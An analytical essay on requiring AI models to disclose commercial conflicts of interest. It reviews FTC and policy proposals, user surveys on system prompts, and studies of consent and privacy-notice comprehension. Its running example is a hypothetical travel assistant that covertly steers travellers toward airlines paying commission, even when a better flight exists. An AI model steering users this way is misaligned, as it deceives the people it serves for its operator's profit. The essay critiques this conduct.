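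In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) find a similar gap in the rest of the AI Act. The Act classifies a system's risk by its intended use, so an assistant that picks services because they pay its operator may fit none of the high-risk categories, even if its customers pay higher fees as a result.

American law focuses more on payments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and its endorsement guidelines require disclosure of connections that "might materially affect the weight or credibility" of a recommendation. A $30 commission on a $600 flight seems to qualify. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory cover AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, but say it remains to be seen whether regulators will enforce them there.

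On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed to go further. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat steering as deception, in breach of section 5 of the FTC Act, unless the company tells users about it clearly and persistently. A page on the company's website would probably not be enough. The two commissioners voted unanimously to invite comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

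The FTC's proposal is mainly about politics. In its announcement, the agency describes companies that distort their systems' outputs to achieve undisclosed ideological objectives (FTC, 2026). It cites Colorado's AI Act as a state law that appears to push companies into this, although Colorado had already repealed and replaced the act in May, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note. The FTC's reasoning could still apply to Larkfare. A company that markets an assistant as helpful and suited to a task leads customers to expect answers that serve the task, so a hidden aim makes the marketing misleading.

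In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, an article on the technology site Techdirt, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the FTC's AI policy proposal does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. He also argues that it ignores the First Amendment's protection of free speech, citing a Supreme Court ruling that video games are fully protected even though companies sell them for profit. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. They want the FTC to withdraw the proposal and concentrate on its core work of protecting consumers.

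Another objection is that a model has no neutral state against which to measure steering. The examples and ratings its developer chooses for training always favour some answers over others. This is a serious problem for a rule about ideology, because people disagree about what an unslanted answer on abortion would be. Larkfare's case is easier because an investigator could run the assistant with and without the line about partner airlines, and any consistent difference in its recommendations would show the steering. The test would not work on a bias that Orrin had trained into the model.

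The compelled speech objection also depends on what the notice must contain. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court let a state require advertisers to include factual and uncontroversial information about their services when this would prevent deception. "Four airlines pay us commission" looks like that kind of information, but "this assistant leans to the left" does not. A rule limited to payments and who controls the assistant would therefore be easier to defend in court than the FTC's broader proposal, and it would require most of what a loyalty disclosure contains.

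### Whether to require loyalty instead

Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure has value but does not remove the conflict of interest. A notice helps only if the user has the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if she dislikes what she reads. AI agents make this harder because the user may never see the options the agent rejected, and she may have let it act without asking her. Their example is Amazon, which in May 2026 combined its shopping tools into an agent called Alexa for Shopping. Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether its advertising relationships affect the recommendations.

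They propose a legal duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and deploy agents. A company would have to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions. It could not steer users towards its own or its partners' products in ways that materially undermine their interests. It could use the data it collects only to carry out users' instructions, unless they gave informed consent to other uses. It would also need their approval before certain high-stakes actions. Agency law offers a model for these obligations, but it probably would not impose them by itself because it requires the client to have direct control over the agent's actions, so Congress would have to legislate.

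Disclosure is the first of these four obligations, so the proposal adds to it rather than replacing it. Users would also need to understand what they were agreeing to for their consent to other uses of their data to mean much. Genasci Smith and colleagues report no experiment on whether users can understand such notices. Their view that disclosure fails unless users have the time, attention and skill to use it is plausible, but how often it fails has to be measured.

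The duty would also leave out much of the advice people get from chatbots. It would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and at first mainly in sectors that already have strict rules, such as healthcare and finance. The duty probably wouldn't apply to Larkfare's assistant, because it only recommends a flight and the traveller books it herself. If the assistant booked the flight for her, a court would have to decide whether an extra $60 materially undermined her interests, given that she may have preferred the more expensive airline anyway.

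Enforcement is difficult because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues point out, users cannot see this kind of steering and each loses too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. They therefore propose requiring companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases in which an agent books an expensive partner hotel. But a company that had designed its agent to favour partners might not regard such a booking as an incident. Regulators would need to run their own tests on the agents, and a truthful list of commercial partners would at least help them decide what to test.

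A strict duty could also have drawbacks for users. Commissions pay for services that are free to use, and in Inderst and Ottaviani's model they can direct customers towards the firm with lower costs. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act, which Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss, would prohibit an agent from benefiting itself to the user's detriment. Its literal wording would allow Larkfare to take a commission whenever the paying airline's flight was also the best for the traveller.

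### What users believe and want to know

Whether hidden steering deceives people depends partly on what they expect. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking AI users and found that 43.1% knew system prompts exist, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and only 11.9% had been unaware of them. The 45% figure is less reliable, because people who have just heard about a hidden instruction may feel that they had suspected it all along. The participants were also keen users: 44% used AI at least once a day, and they rated their own knowledge of it at 62 out of 100 on average.

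Many participants were wary of system prompts, though 16.5% saw no risks. When asked to divide 100 points among ten possible risks, participants gave the most, 16.4 on average, to biased worldviews and viewpoints. In open-ended responses, some said that companies might make the AI give answers that benefit the company, or might use the prompt to pursue a hidden agenda. One worried that users would wrongly assume the answers were objective.

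A user who knows that system prompts exist may still not suspect a commission, and would then infer nothing if a company didn't mention one. Because the participants were generally wary, they might discount everything an assistant recommends, as the traveller did when she read only that "some flights are promoted".

Of the 109 participants, 67.9% definitely wanted some transparency about system prompts, 21.1% wanted it in certain situations (such as when the AI gives legal, medical or financial advice), and 11% did not want it. Most still wanted transparency even though 72.5% of participants accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks.

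Respondents differed on what they wanted to see and when. Nearly 60% of those who answered wanted information when they first use a system, and about 55% wanted it after updates or available in the settings. Across all these occasions, the full prompt was the most popular format, with 27% of choices, ahead of a summary with 22.8%. But the summary was the most popular format for the start of a new chat, with 39.3%, and the full prompt was the most popular in the settings, with 47.2%. Neumann and colleagues therefore suggest a short guide, with the full text also available. Their sample guide describes the prompt as prioritising safety and accuracy, but omits who wrote it or who profits.

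Stating these preferences took no effort, whereas reading a 2,000-word prompt would take about eight minutes. The survey also offered ten reasons for wanting transparency, such as learning the system's capabilities, limitations or style, but none was about payments or commercial interests. So the 89% who want transparency may not be asking for a loyalty disclosure. Some might care more about changing the system than reading about it, since 78.9% wanted some influence over system prompts, though only 8.3% wanted to edit them without restriction. If travellers could turn off Larkfare's preference for partner airlines, they would not have to discount its recommendations for that bias.

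Xu and colleagues did ask about payments, in an exploratory survey of 48 people in April 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements. In that survey, 56.3% expected advertisements in chatbots' answers within a year, but 64.6% called them unacceptable and only 4.2% acceptable. More than a third of the written responses mentioned trust and objectivity. One participant feared that trust in AI would keep people from noticing hidden advertisements that bias their choices. The sample is too small to represent chatbot users in general. Neither survey asked people who directs a particular chatbot or who pays its operator, so neither measured how often they would be wrong.

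## Comprehension trials in medical consent

Before people join a clinical trial, they must be told what it involves and agree to take part. Medical researchers have quizzed many thousands of participants on what they were told, so consent to research is probably the most thoroughly tested form of disclosure. Participants have good reason to pay attention, and a doctor or nurse often explains the consent form to them. Even so, only about half understand how their treatment is chosen.

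### Why consent is easy to test

Shiely, Murphy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets* that informed consent is a regulatory requirement for recruiting people to trials. Every trial therefore needs a disclosure, and researchers could test whether participants understand it. The disclosure usually covers the trial's purpose and methods, its risks and benefits, and the freedom to leave. Researchers know the right answers and can question participants the same day.

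Medical ethics also gives a reason to ask whether users understand what an AI system discloses. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) lists disclosure and understanding as separate conditions of valid consent. Agency law does not list them separately.

A trial participant gets far more help than a user of Larkfare's travel assistant would. Staff go through the form with her, sometimes for an hour or more, and she can take it home. But she has far more to learn, since a consent form can run to 7,000 words, while Larkfare's sample notice has 52. The percentages from consent trials therefore don't predict how many travellers would understand the notice, but they help show which kinds of statement people misunderstand and what helps them understand.

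### What participants understand

Tam and colleagues pooled 103 studies from a search that ran to October 2013, covering 135 groups of participants. On average, 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 74.7% that taking part was voluntary. Fewer understood that they might receive a placebo (53.3%) or that their treatment would be assigned at random (52.1%). Results varied widely between studies, so these averages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for understanding random assignment runs from 41.3% to 62.7%.

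The way researchers test comprehension affects the results. While 67% of participants understood the risks and side effects, only 54.9% could name one. People also did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words, probably because a list of options lets them recognise an answer they could not have produced. Similarly, a traveller might tick "the assistant may favour some airlines" on a questionnaire without being able to say which flights to be wary of.

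Understanding did not improve over the 30 years the studies cover. Tam and colleagues suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, trials may have become harder to explain, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or there may have been too little data to reveal a change. A 2024 meta-analysis seemed to update these figures, but the editors of *PLOS One* retracted it over concerns about manipulation of the publication process (*Retraction*, 2025).

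*The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies, excluding those based on interviews and those that did not publish their questionnaire. Between 10% and 96% of participants understood randomisation, depending on the study. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. Differences in the participants, the explanations and the questions all contribute to these gaps, and the review cannot separate their effects.

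One of the 14 studies compared how much rheumatology patients in Argentina knew about their trial with how much they thought they knew. Just over half (51.4%) rated their knowledge as high, but only 14.3% scored high on the test. Of the patients, 83.5% recalled reading the whole consent form. If a company asked its users whether a loyalty disclosure was clear, people who had misunderstood it could therefore say yes.

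The 13 topics that Tam and colleagues tracked do not include a researcher's financial interest in the treatment, which is the part of a consent form that most resembles a commission.

### Why facts are easier than mechanisms

The right to withdraw is a single rule, so a participant who remembers the sentence "You may leave at any time" can answer a question about it. To understand randomisation, she has to grasp that chance will decide her treatment, rather than she or her doctor, and that the researchers want this because groups picked by doctors might differ from the start. Randomisation also contradicts her experience, since doctors normally choose treatments to suit their patients.

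Many trial leaflets do not explain why treatments are allocated at random. Shiely and colleagues collected 280 leaflets from trials in Ireland and the UK. Nearly half (48%) described the procedure, for example by saying that a computer would allocate the treatments, but only 32.4% explained that this made the comparison fair. Readers who are not told the purpose may come up with their own. In *Trusting relationships between patients with non-curative cancer and healthcare professionals*, a cancer patient recalls being told that the computer's selection was random, but thought that staff would enter details of the patient's condition and the computer would work out which treatment was more appropriate.

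Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions follow the same pattern. *Experimenting with modifications to consent forms in comparative effectiveness research* asked people how a trial would decide each patient's treatment. With one form, 44% correctly chose random assignment by computer, 47% thought a doctor would pick what was best for each patient, and 9% thought a family member would decide. Guessing would have split the wrong answers about evenly, so most people who answered wrongly seem to have held a definite belief that the form did not change. Changing the form's key information raised the correct answers to 59%.

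Facts are not always easier to understand, however. In *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, 80 men with prostate cancer answered questions about a trial that compared surgery with radiotherapy. More than 80% knew about randomisation, but fewer than half knew about the trial's risks or that the treatment was unproven. Perhaps the two treatments were so different that the men readily noticed they would be assigned one by chance. The risks were also simple facts, but they were unwelcome. How well people understand a statement may therefore depend as much on whether it fits what they expect or hope as on how complicated it is.

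Repetition can help people understand the harder ideas. *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial* reports that participants in an African trial understood randomisation and placebo poorly at first, but explained them more accurately after further sessions with staff.

Larkfare's notice contains both kinds of information. Most readers could probably repeat "Four airlines pay Larkfare commission", but to use that fact, a traveller has to work out how the payment changes the weight of each recommendation. Larkfare could help by stating the consequence and the reason as well as the payment: "We earn more when you choose these airlines, so check other sites before you book one."

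### Therapeutic misconception

A patient has a therapeutic misconception if she thinks that a trial's procedures are designed for her own treatment, when their purpose is to answer a research question. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) applies the term to patients who are convinced they are getting a new treatment and don't know that they might get the standard one or a placebo. It distinguishes this from misestimation, in which a patient expects too much benefit. Tam and colleagues defined therapeutic misconception more narrowly, as not knowing that success is uncertain, and found that 62.4% of participants did not have it.

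Knowing the risks does not necessarily correct the therapeutic misconception. Participants in phase I trials, which mainly test a drug's safety and dosage, were more likely than other trial participants to understand the risks and their freedom to leave. But they were less likely to understand the trial's purpose and more likely to have the misconception.

The misconception may also affect what people decide. In the first consent-form experiment, 94% of those who misunderstood both what the study was testing and how it assigned treatments were willing to enrol a family member, compared with 65% of those who understood both. The researchers did not assign people to misunderstand, so some of this gap may arise because people who generally trust doctors read less carefully and are more willing to enrol.

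A traveller who assumes that Larkfare's assistant works for her makes a similar mistake. Patients infer a doctor's purpose from the hospital setting and years of ordinary care, and a traveller may infer the assistant's purpose from its helpful tone and attention to her request. Both can also misread a correct disclosure to fit what they already believe. The cancer patient understood random selection as a tailored choice, and a traveller could similarly assume that a paying airline had been vetted. Colombo and colleagues' distinction also applies, since a traveller may be wrong about whom the assistant works for, or may know this and misjudge how much it matters.

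The comparison fails in several ways, most of which make the traveller's position worse. Researchers usually run a trial because they do not know which treatment is better, so a patient whose treatment is assigned at random need not expect worse care. Larkfare's assistant favours the paying airlines even when it has information showing that another flight is better. An ethics committee has also reviewed the trial, and the patient's doctors still have duties towards her, while the traveller has no comparable protection.

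On the other hand, chatbot users may start out more suspicious, as many of those in Neumann and colleagues' survey did. A patient with incurable cancer has much more reason to hope that the trial is meant to help her than a traveller has to hope that a booking site serves her interests, so the traveller's error might be easier to correct. But the traveller has to apply what she has learned to each recommendation, whereas the patient mainly has to decide whether to enrol.

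### What raises comprehension

*Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve consent, all from randomised trials, and pooled the results that had suitable data. Enhanced forms, most of which used simpler wording or a clearer layout, did best by far, with a very large effect size of 1.73, although their effect looks different in the quiz scores.

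| Method | Comparisons | With a significant gain | Median gain in score | Pooled effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced form | 22 | 9 | 3 points | 1.73 |
| Multimedia, such as video | 16 | 5 | 4 points | 0.30, not significant |
| Extended discussion | 6 | 3 | 10.5 points | 0.53 |
| Quiz with feedback | 3 | 1 | 11 points | Not pooled |

The medians come from the percentage scores in the review's tables and exclude two comparisons without them. Of the 21 enhanced forms with scores, 14 either lowered the average score or raised it by at most five percentage points. Only five raised it by more than ten. The biggest gain, from 45% to 67%, came from a 1969 experiment with 44 hospital employees. Measured in points, enhanced forms did no better than multimedia.

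A small gain in points can produce a large effect size if people's scores lie close together. A gain of four points gives an effect size of 0.25 if the standard deviation is 16 points, but 1.73 if it is 2.3 points. But with a spread that small, nearly everyone would score within five points of the average, which is one question on a 20-question quiz.

The choice of trials probably matters more. Nishimura and colleagues could pool only 11 studies of enhanced forms, and most of the studies they left out had found no significant gain. The effect size was 2.23 in the eight simulations, where people only imagined joining a trial, but 0.57 and not statistically significant in the three studies with real trials.

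Even with these explanations, an effect size of 1.73 is hard to reconcile with the individual results. A trial that splits 100 people evenly needs an effect size of only about 0.4 to reach significance, yet 13 of the 22 comparisons had at least 100 participants and did not reach it. One possible cause is that the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, was used in place of the standard deviation. In a group of 50 people, the standard error is about one-seventh of the standard deviation, so this mistake would make the effect size about seven times too large. The review's tables do not show whether this happened. Someone redesigning a disclosure should expect a gain of a few points, and occasionally a much larger one.

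Extended discussion looks more promising, but only six comparisons tested it, and the review reports its pooled effect as 0.53 in the summary and 1.03 in the results. In the largest comparison, with 230 cancer patients, those who also spoke with an oncology nurse by telephone scored 83%, against 66% for the rest. For parents in Vellore, India, a nurse-led group discussion worked no better than individual counselling, which was already a conversation. Both groups scored 73%.

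### Shorter forms

Two more recent trials tested shorter forms with larger samples than most of the earlier studies. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 clinics in a real trial of when to start HIV treatment to use a consent form of either 5,927 or 1,821 words, and 4,229 participants completed a survey. With the short form, 80.2% understood randomisation, compared with 82% with the long one, and total comprehension scores did not differ significantly either.

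Cutting the consent form's text by two-thirds had no detectable effect on comprehension. The short form was only about one school grade easier to read, and nearly half of the clinics usually spent an hour or more explaining the trial. Those conversations may have affected comprehension more than either form did.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) tested consent forms without an accompanying conversation. They asked 334 American adults to read a form online, imagine they were patients considering a stroke-prevention trial, and answer 14 questions without looking back at the form.

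| Form | Words | Average score | Could name the drug's most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages, from a real trial | 7,080 | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| 14 pages, rewritten | 3,941 | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| 3 pages, rewritten | 1,376 | 69.3% | 57.3% |

Readers of the 14-page form scored highest. Both rewritten forms used short sentences, simple words and tables, and were readable below a sixth-grade level, so the difficulty of the language probably does not explain the ten-point gap between them. The three-page form probably left out explanation that readers needed, and more of its readers wanted further information about the study's procedures. In all three groups, over 93% felt well informed or very well informed, including those who got a third of the questions wrong.

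Emanuel and colleagues tested people who had no illness at stake, on one kind of trial. They also put timers on each page to encourage reading, which a booking site probably wouldn't do. Their result is still a reason not to judge a disclosure by its brevity. A notice that said only "We may earn commission" would be easier to read than Larkfare's 52 words but would give the traveller much less to reason with.

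### Quizzes and teach-back

People can learn from a quiz that is meant to measure their understanding. In a 1983 trial with 100 elderly volunteers, which Nishimura and colleagues include, people who made mistakes took the quiz again, up to three times, and the average score was 89% instead of 69%. But someone who has seen a question before may just remember the answer. Colombo and colleagues summarise an earlier review in which all five trials of quizzes with feedback found improvement, though according to that review some of the improvement might be rote memory.

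Teach-back reduces this problem. A staff member asks the patient to explain the information in her own words, corrects any misunderstandings, and may ask again. Colombo and colleagues also cite a 2013 review of six studies. Comprehension was highest in the two that used teach-back, or a similar method of teaching until the person understands, and lowest in the two that changed the form's reading level.

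Teach-back takes staff time, and few doctors seem to use it routinely. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which only 17% of internal medicine residents said they regularly asked patients to explain their discharge plans. Software could check understanding every time. Larkfare's assistant might ask, "Suppose an airline that doesn't pay us has the cheapest flight. Which would I recommend first?" If a traveller answered wrongly, the assistant could correct her before she booked. But many travellers would resent the test, and Larkfare would earn less if the test helped them understand the assistant's loyalties.

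### Software that explains a consent form

Bickmore and colleagues tried an early version in 2009, which Nishimura and colleagues describe. An interactive computer character took healthy volunteers through a consent form for an imaginary trial. They scored 42%, against 39% for those with a human guide. The comparison had only 18 people, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Volunteers with adequate health literacy did significantly better with either guide than by reading alone.

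Later work on electronic consent is encouraging but hard to interpret. *Patient Perspectives and Preferences for Consent in the Digital Health Context* reports that an electronic format improved comprehension in 11 of 15 studies. That count doesn't show how much comprehension improved, and the formats ranged from videos to apps with optional links.

Unlike a video, a language model can answer a patient's own questions. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies, only five of which tested AI in the consent conversation itself. It describes three randomised trials in detail, all about consent to treatment. In the first, patients due to have coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, either received the usual explanation from a doctor or asked GPT-3 their questions. Those who used GPT-3 understood the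 risks significantly better and were about equally satisfied.

The other two trials are weaker evidence about comprehension. In one, men considering a vasectomy either talked to ChatGPT before their appointment or had only the standard consultation. The ChatGPT group's consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6, and doctors rated the group's understanding at 8.8 on average, against 6.7 for the other men. These ratings may reflect the patients' confidence as much as their knowledge. In the third trial, patients having a knee replaced were less anxious and more satisfied, but both can improve without any gain in understanding.

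Studies of simplified documents have the same limitation. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review from October 2026, covers surgical consent texts that models wrote or edited. Many of the texts were easier to read, but none of the studies showed that patients understood them better. In one study on liver surgery, a model's edits improved two measures of readability, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower than before. Another review, *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, reports that over 80% of people who read GPT-4's summaries of cancer-trial forms said they understood better. GPT-4 made errors when it went beyond the source text. Current models are much more capable than GPT-3 or GPT-4 and probably make fewer errors, but better models do not make up for the lack of comprehension tests.

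People may also ask software things they would not ask a doctor. In a Canadian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska review, 10% of trial participants admitted they had been afraid to ask questions. *RESPECT*, which presents a conversational AI system for research consent, suggests that such systems could help people who defer to authority or want to seem like model participants.

The most useful finding for an assistant that answers questions about itself is that conversation tends to help people understand more than a better form does. Larkfare's traveller could ask "Does this airline pay you?" while she is deciding, and get an answer about that flight instead of a general statement about four unnamed airlines. The answer would tell her which way the assistant is steering her, which the sample notice omits. But she would have to think of the question first, so every user would still need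 to see a short statement before the conversation.

In the consent trials, the software explained medical facts or a document that someone else had written, so researchers could check its answers against an independent source. It also had no commercial stake in whether the patient agreed. Larkfare's assistant, by contrast, would be explaining its own operator's interests, on the operator's instructions, to someone whose purchase earns the operator money. A fluent explanation could then strengthen a false belief as easily as it could correct one.

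## Whether people open, read and understand privacy notices and terms

Someone who buys software or joins a social network usually gets only a link to the terms and has nobody to explain them, whereas a participant in a medical trial does. Very few people open the link. Many also assume that a privacy policy protects them just because it exists. Travellers might likewise leave a loyalty disclosure unread and feel safer because it is there.

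### What browsing logs show

People overstate how much they read, so records of their behaviour are better evidence than their own accounts. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. One or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, the contract that sets out how buyers may use the software and what they can claim if it fails.

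An earlier version of the paper, by Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a slightly smaller sample. The households had agreed to let a research company record every page they visited, but had no reason to think anyone was interested in licences. In January 2007 they made 120,545 visits to software sellers that made reading the licence optional. They opened a licence on 55 of those visits, for a median of 29 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long and would take eight to ten minutes to read.

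Some of these visitors were only looking for a manual or a repair, so the researchers also counted people who had begun to pay. Of the 3,534 people who did so during the month, six had opened a licence. Visitors were more likely to open one if the company was small or the software was free, perhaps because they had more reason to be suspicious. If travellers behave the same way, they will check an unfamiliar site such as Larkfare more often than a famous one, even if the famous one takes larger commissions.

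People may not read a notice shown on their screen. In *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, Sauro examined logs of about 2,500 people who saw a licence while installing software. The median time on that screen was six seconds. At 250 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 25 words, or half of Larkfare's notice.

Logs record whether a page was open and for how long, but not whether anyone understood it. Bakos and colleagues counted anyone who had the licence open for at least a second as a reader, so some of their readers may have clicked by accident, and others may have read the legal language without following it. A shopper who never opened the licence could also have learned its terms elsewhere, but when the researchers checked 25 popular consumer and technology sites, they found only three shoppers who had visited a page about licence terms. Logs are therefore better evidence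 that someone didn't understand a contract than that they did, because nobody can learn what a 2,277-word contract says by looking at it for six seconds.

*Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) points out that disclosure has to get more people to read and then has to affect what they decide. In the 2009 data, 12% of the shoppers who opened a licence went on to the checkout, against 9% of those who did not. The difference means little with only 49 readers, and serious buyers may simply look at more pages. An operator's chat logs could reveal more, since a traveller who types "Which four airlines?" has evidently read the notice.

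### A social network that wanted a kidney

For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) invented a social network called NameDrop and invited 543 students to join. Most of the students agreed to terms of service that said NameDrop would pass their data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and that required them to hand over their first-born child as payment.

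Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*. This time the terms required users to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery themselves. Users who couldn't spare a kidney would have to give up another body part, such as a hand or an eyeball.

| | Students | Adults aged 50 or over |
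|---|---|---|
| Accepted the privacy policy without opening it | 74% | 77.6% |
| Median time on the policy, among those who opened it | 14 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Median time on the terms, which everyone had to pass through | 14 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Accepted the terms | 93% | 83.4% |
| Missed the absurd clause, by the researchers' count | 98% | 99.2% |

The last row is the weakest evidence. In the second experiment, only four participants mentioned organs when the researchers asked them to describe any concerns. But 83 people had rejected the terms, and someone who noticed the clause might have taken it for a joke and written nothing. Participants also believed that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to be careful than real customers. The reading times are stronger evidence, because even at 300 words a minute,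 a person can read only 160 of the 4,741 words in 32 seconds.

The older adults described their habits more favorably than their behavior warranted. Just under half said they often or sometimes accept policies without opening them, but more than three-quarters had just done so. They also claimed to have spent, on average, over 16 minutes on Facebook's privacy policy when they joined.

Showing the text instead of linking to it may help when the text is short. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of 64 people accepted a policy without clicking the link to it. Another group was shown the 451-word policy itself and looked at it for close to a minute. That is much longer than the six seconds in Sauro's logs, perhaps because people are more careful in an experiment than when they install software at home.

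Participants in both NameDrop experiments described policies as a nuisance that kept them from what they had come to do. One older adult was "excited to start exploring". In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, also called *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar (2016) concludes that people see no reason to read policies, a problem beyond the policies' length and complexity. A traveller about to ask for flights to Lisbon probably feels the same. But once the assistant has recommended a $600 flight, a sentence about the commission concerns what she is trying to do.

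### How long it would take to read every policy

Even a conscientious person could not read every privacy policy she meets. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading the policy of every different website an American visits in a year would take 244 hours. That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. They multiplied ten minutes per policy by 1,462 sites a year. The ten minutes is the time needed to read 2,514 words, the median policy length at 75 popular sites, at 250 words a minute. They estimated the number of sites from audience figures collected by the research company Nielsen. With lower and higher values for both inputs, the estimate ranges from 181 to 304 hours.

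This assumes that she reads each policy word for word, once a year, and never compares one company's policy with another's. The number of sites is the least reliable part of the estimate. Nielsen's average was 105 different sites a month for home and work together, but McDonald and Cranor's figures for the two places add up to 171. With 105 sites and the same allowance for repeat visits, the total would be about 150 hours. That allowance also implies that about 70% of the sites a person visits in an average month are ones she hasn't already visited that year, which seems high.

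Understanding a policy takes longer than reading it. McDonald and Cranor gave each of 212 people one of six policies and asked five questions about it, such as whether the company could add them to a marketing list. The median time ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, depending on the policy. The longest policy had nearly seven times as many words as the shortest, so a shorter notice may not save readers as much effort as its word count suggests.

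### Reassurance from an unread notice

A privacy policy describes what a company does with personal data, which may include selling it. Many people think it is a promise not to sell the data. In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) brought together six national surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. Each survey included a false statement about what a privacy policy means, such as that a site with a privacy policy will not share a visitor's information without permission. Excluding people who were unsure, 54% to 73% accepted the statement.

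The misunderstanding seems to have become less common since then. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, put the same statement about permission to 2,014 adults in 2022. A third thought it was true, 44% correctly called it false, and 23% did not know. Of those who answered true or false, 43% were wrong, compared with 63% in 2015. Part of the fall may come from a change of method, because people answered the earlier surveys by telephone and most answered this one online, where choosing "don't know" may be easier.

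The 2022 survey also asked whether the law requires a travel site that compares airlines to include the lowest prices. Only 28% knew that it does not, while 23% said it does and 49% did not know. Believing in such a law would directly affect Larkfare's customers because, as Turow and colleagues observe, someone who believes in it may not bother to check other sites.

In a 2012 survey, 62% of people who misread the phrase "privacy policy" agreed that existing laws and business practices protected consumers' privacy reasonably well, against 40% of those who understood it. The survey cannot show whether one belief causes the other, since trusting people may hold both. But false reassurance can change what people do. Turow and colleagues cite experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein in which people shared more personal data when they felt in control of its release.

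According to a Pew Research Center article, Turow thinks the confusion begins with what people assume it means for a company to have a privacy policy. The term "loyalty disclosure" can mislead people in the same way. A traveller who reads only those words above the chat box could conclude that the assistant is loyal to her or, on a travel site, that it offers frequent-flyer points. The first mistake would lead her to trust its recommendations more than if Larkfare had printed nothing, and a company with serious conflicts of interest would benefit most.

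The 2018 paper proposes that a site should be allowed to use the phrase "privacy policy" only if it does not share data without permission. Other sites would use a heading such as "what we do with your information". Larkfare could go further and state the main fact in its heading, "Airlines pay us for some recommendations". Someone who read only that heading would learn about the payments and have no reason to feel reassured.

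The size of the danger is uncertain. The surveys measured what people think a phrase means, but not how much the presence of a policy reassures them. An experiment that randomly showed people the same site with or without a policy would measure that. General distrust of companies may also limit how reassuring a policy is. In 2022, only 14% of Americans agreed that companies could be trusted to use personal data with people's best interests in mind.

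An inaccurate notice can falsely reassure the users who read it. Each app in Apple's App Store has a standard label summarising how it uses data, based on what the developer reports. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues cite a January 2021 spot check in which the *Washington Post* found inaccurate labels and warned that they could give users a false sense of security.

### The case against mandated disclosure

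The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that requiring companies to inform people is a flawed way to protect them, and that better drafting will not fix it. Ben-Shahar had already argued, in Bakos and colleagues' summary, that nobody reads the fine print in contracts even when reading is easy, so rules that give people more opportunity to read it are useless and possibly dangerous.

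Each required disclosure may look reasonable by itself, but together they are far more than anyone could read. Larkfare's notice would add little, since it takes about 12 seconds to read. Reading one of that length on all 1,462 of McDonald and Cranor's sites would take five hours a year. But if Larkfare shows the notice only once, it competes for attention with the cookie banner, the accuracy warning and the identity disclosure, just when the traveller wants to begin. If the assistant repeats all 52 words with every recommendation, reading them will take her two minutes a day at ten recommendations a day, and she will probably learn to skip them. A single sentence beside sponsored flights would avoid most of the repetition, but she could infer nothing from its absence unless she knew that Larkfare always adds it when an airline pays.

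Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosures are too hard for many readers, who lack the literacy, numeracy or background knowledge to use them. Larkfare's notice, like a description of randomisation, is easier to read than to apply, and a traveller who reads it at the start also has to remember it throughout the conversation. The assistant could apply it for her when it gives advice, by saying, "This airline pays us $30. Another nonstop within the same hour costs $60 less." She would then know what to compare, though she still would not know how strongly the assistant favours the airlines that pay.

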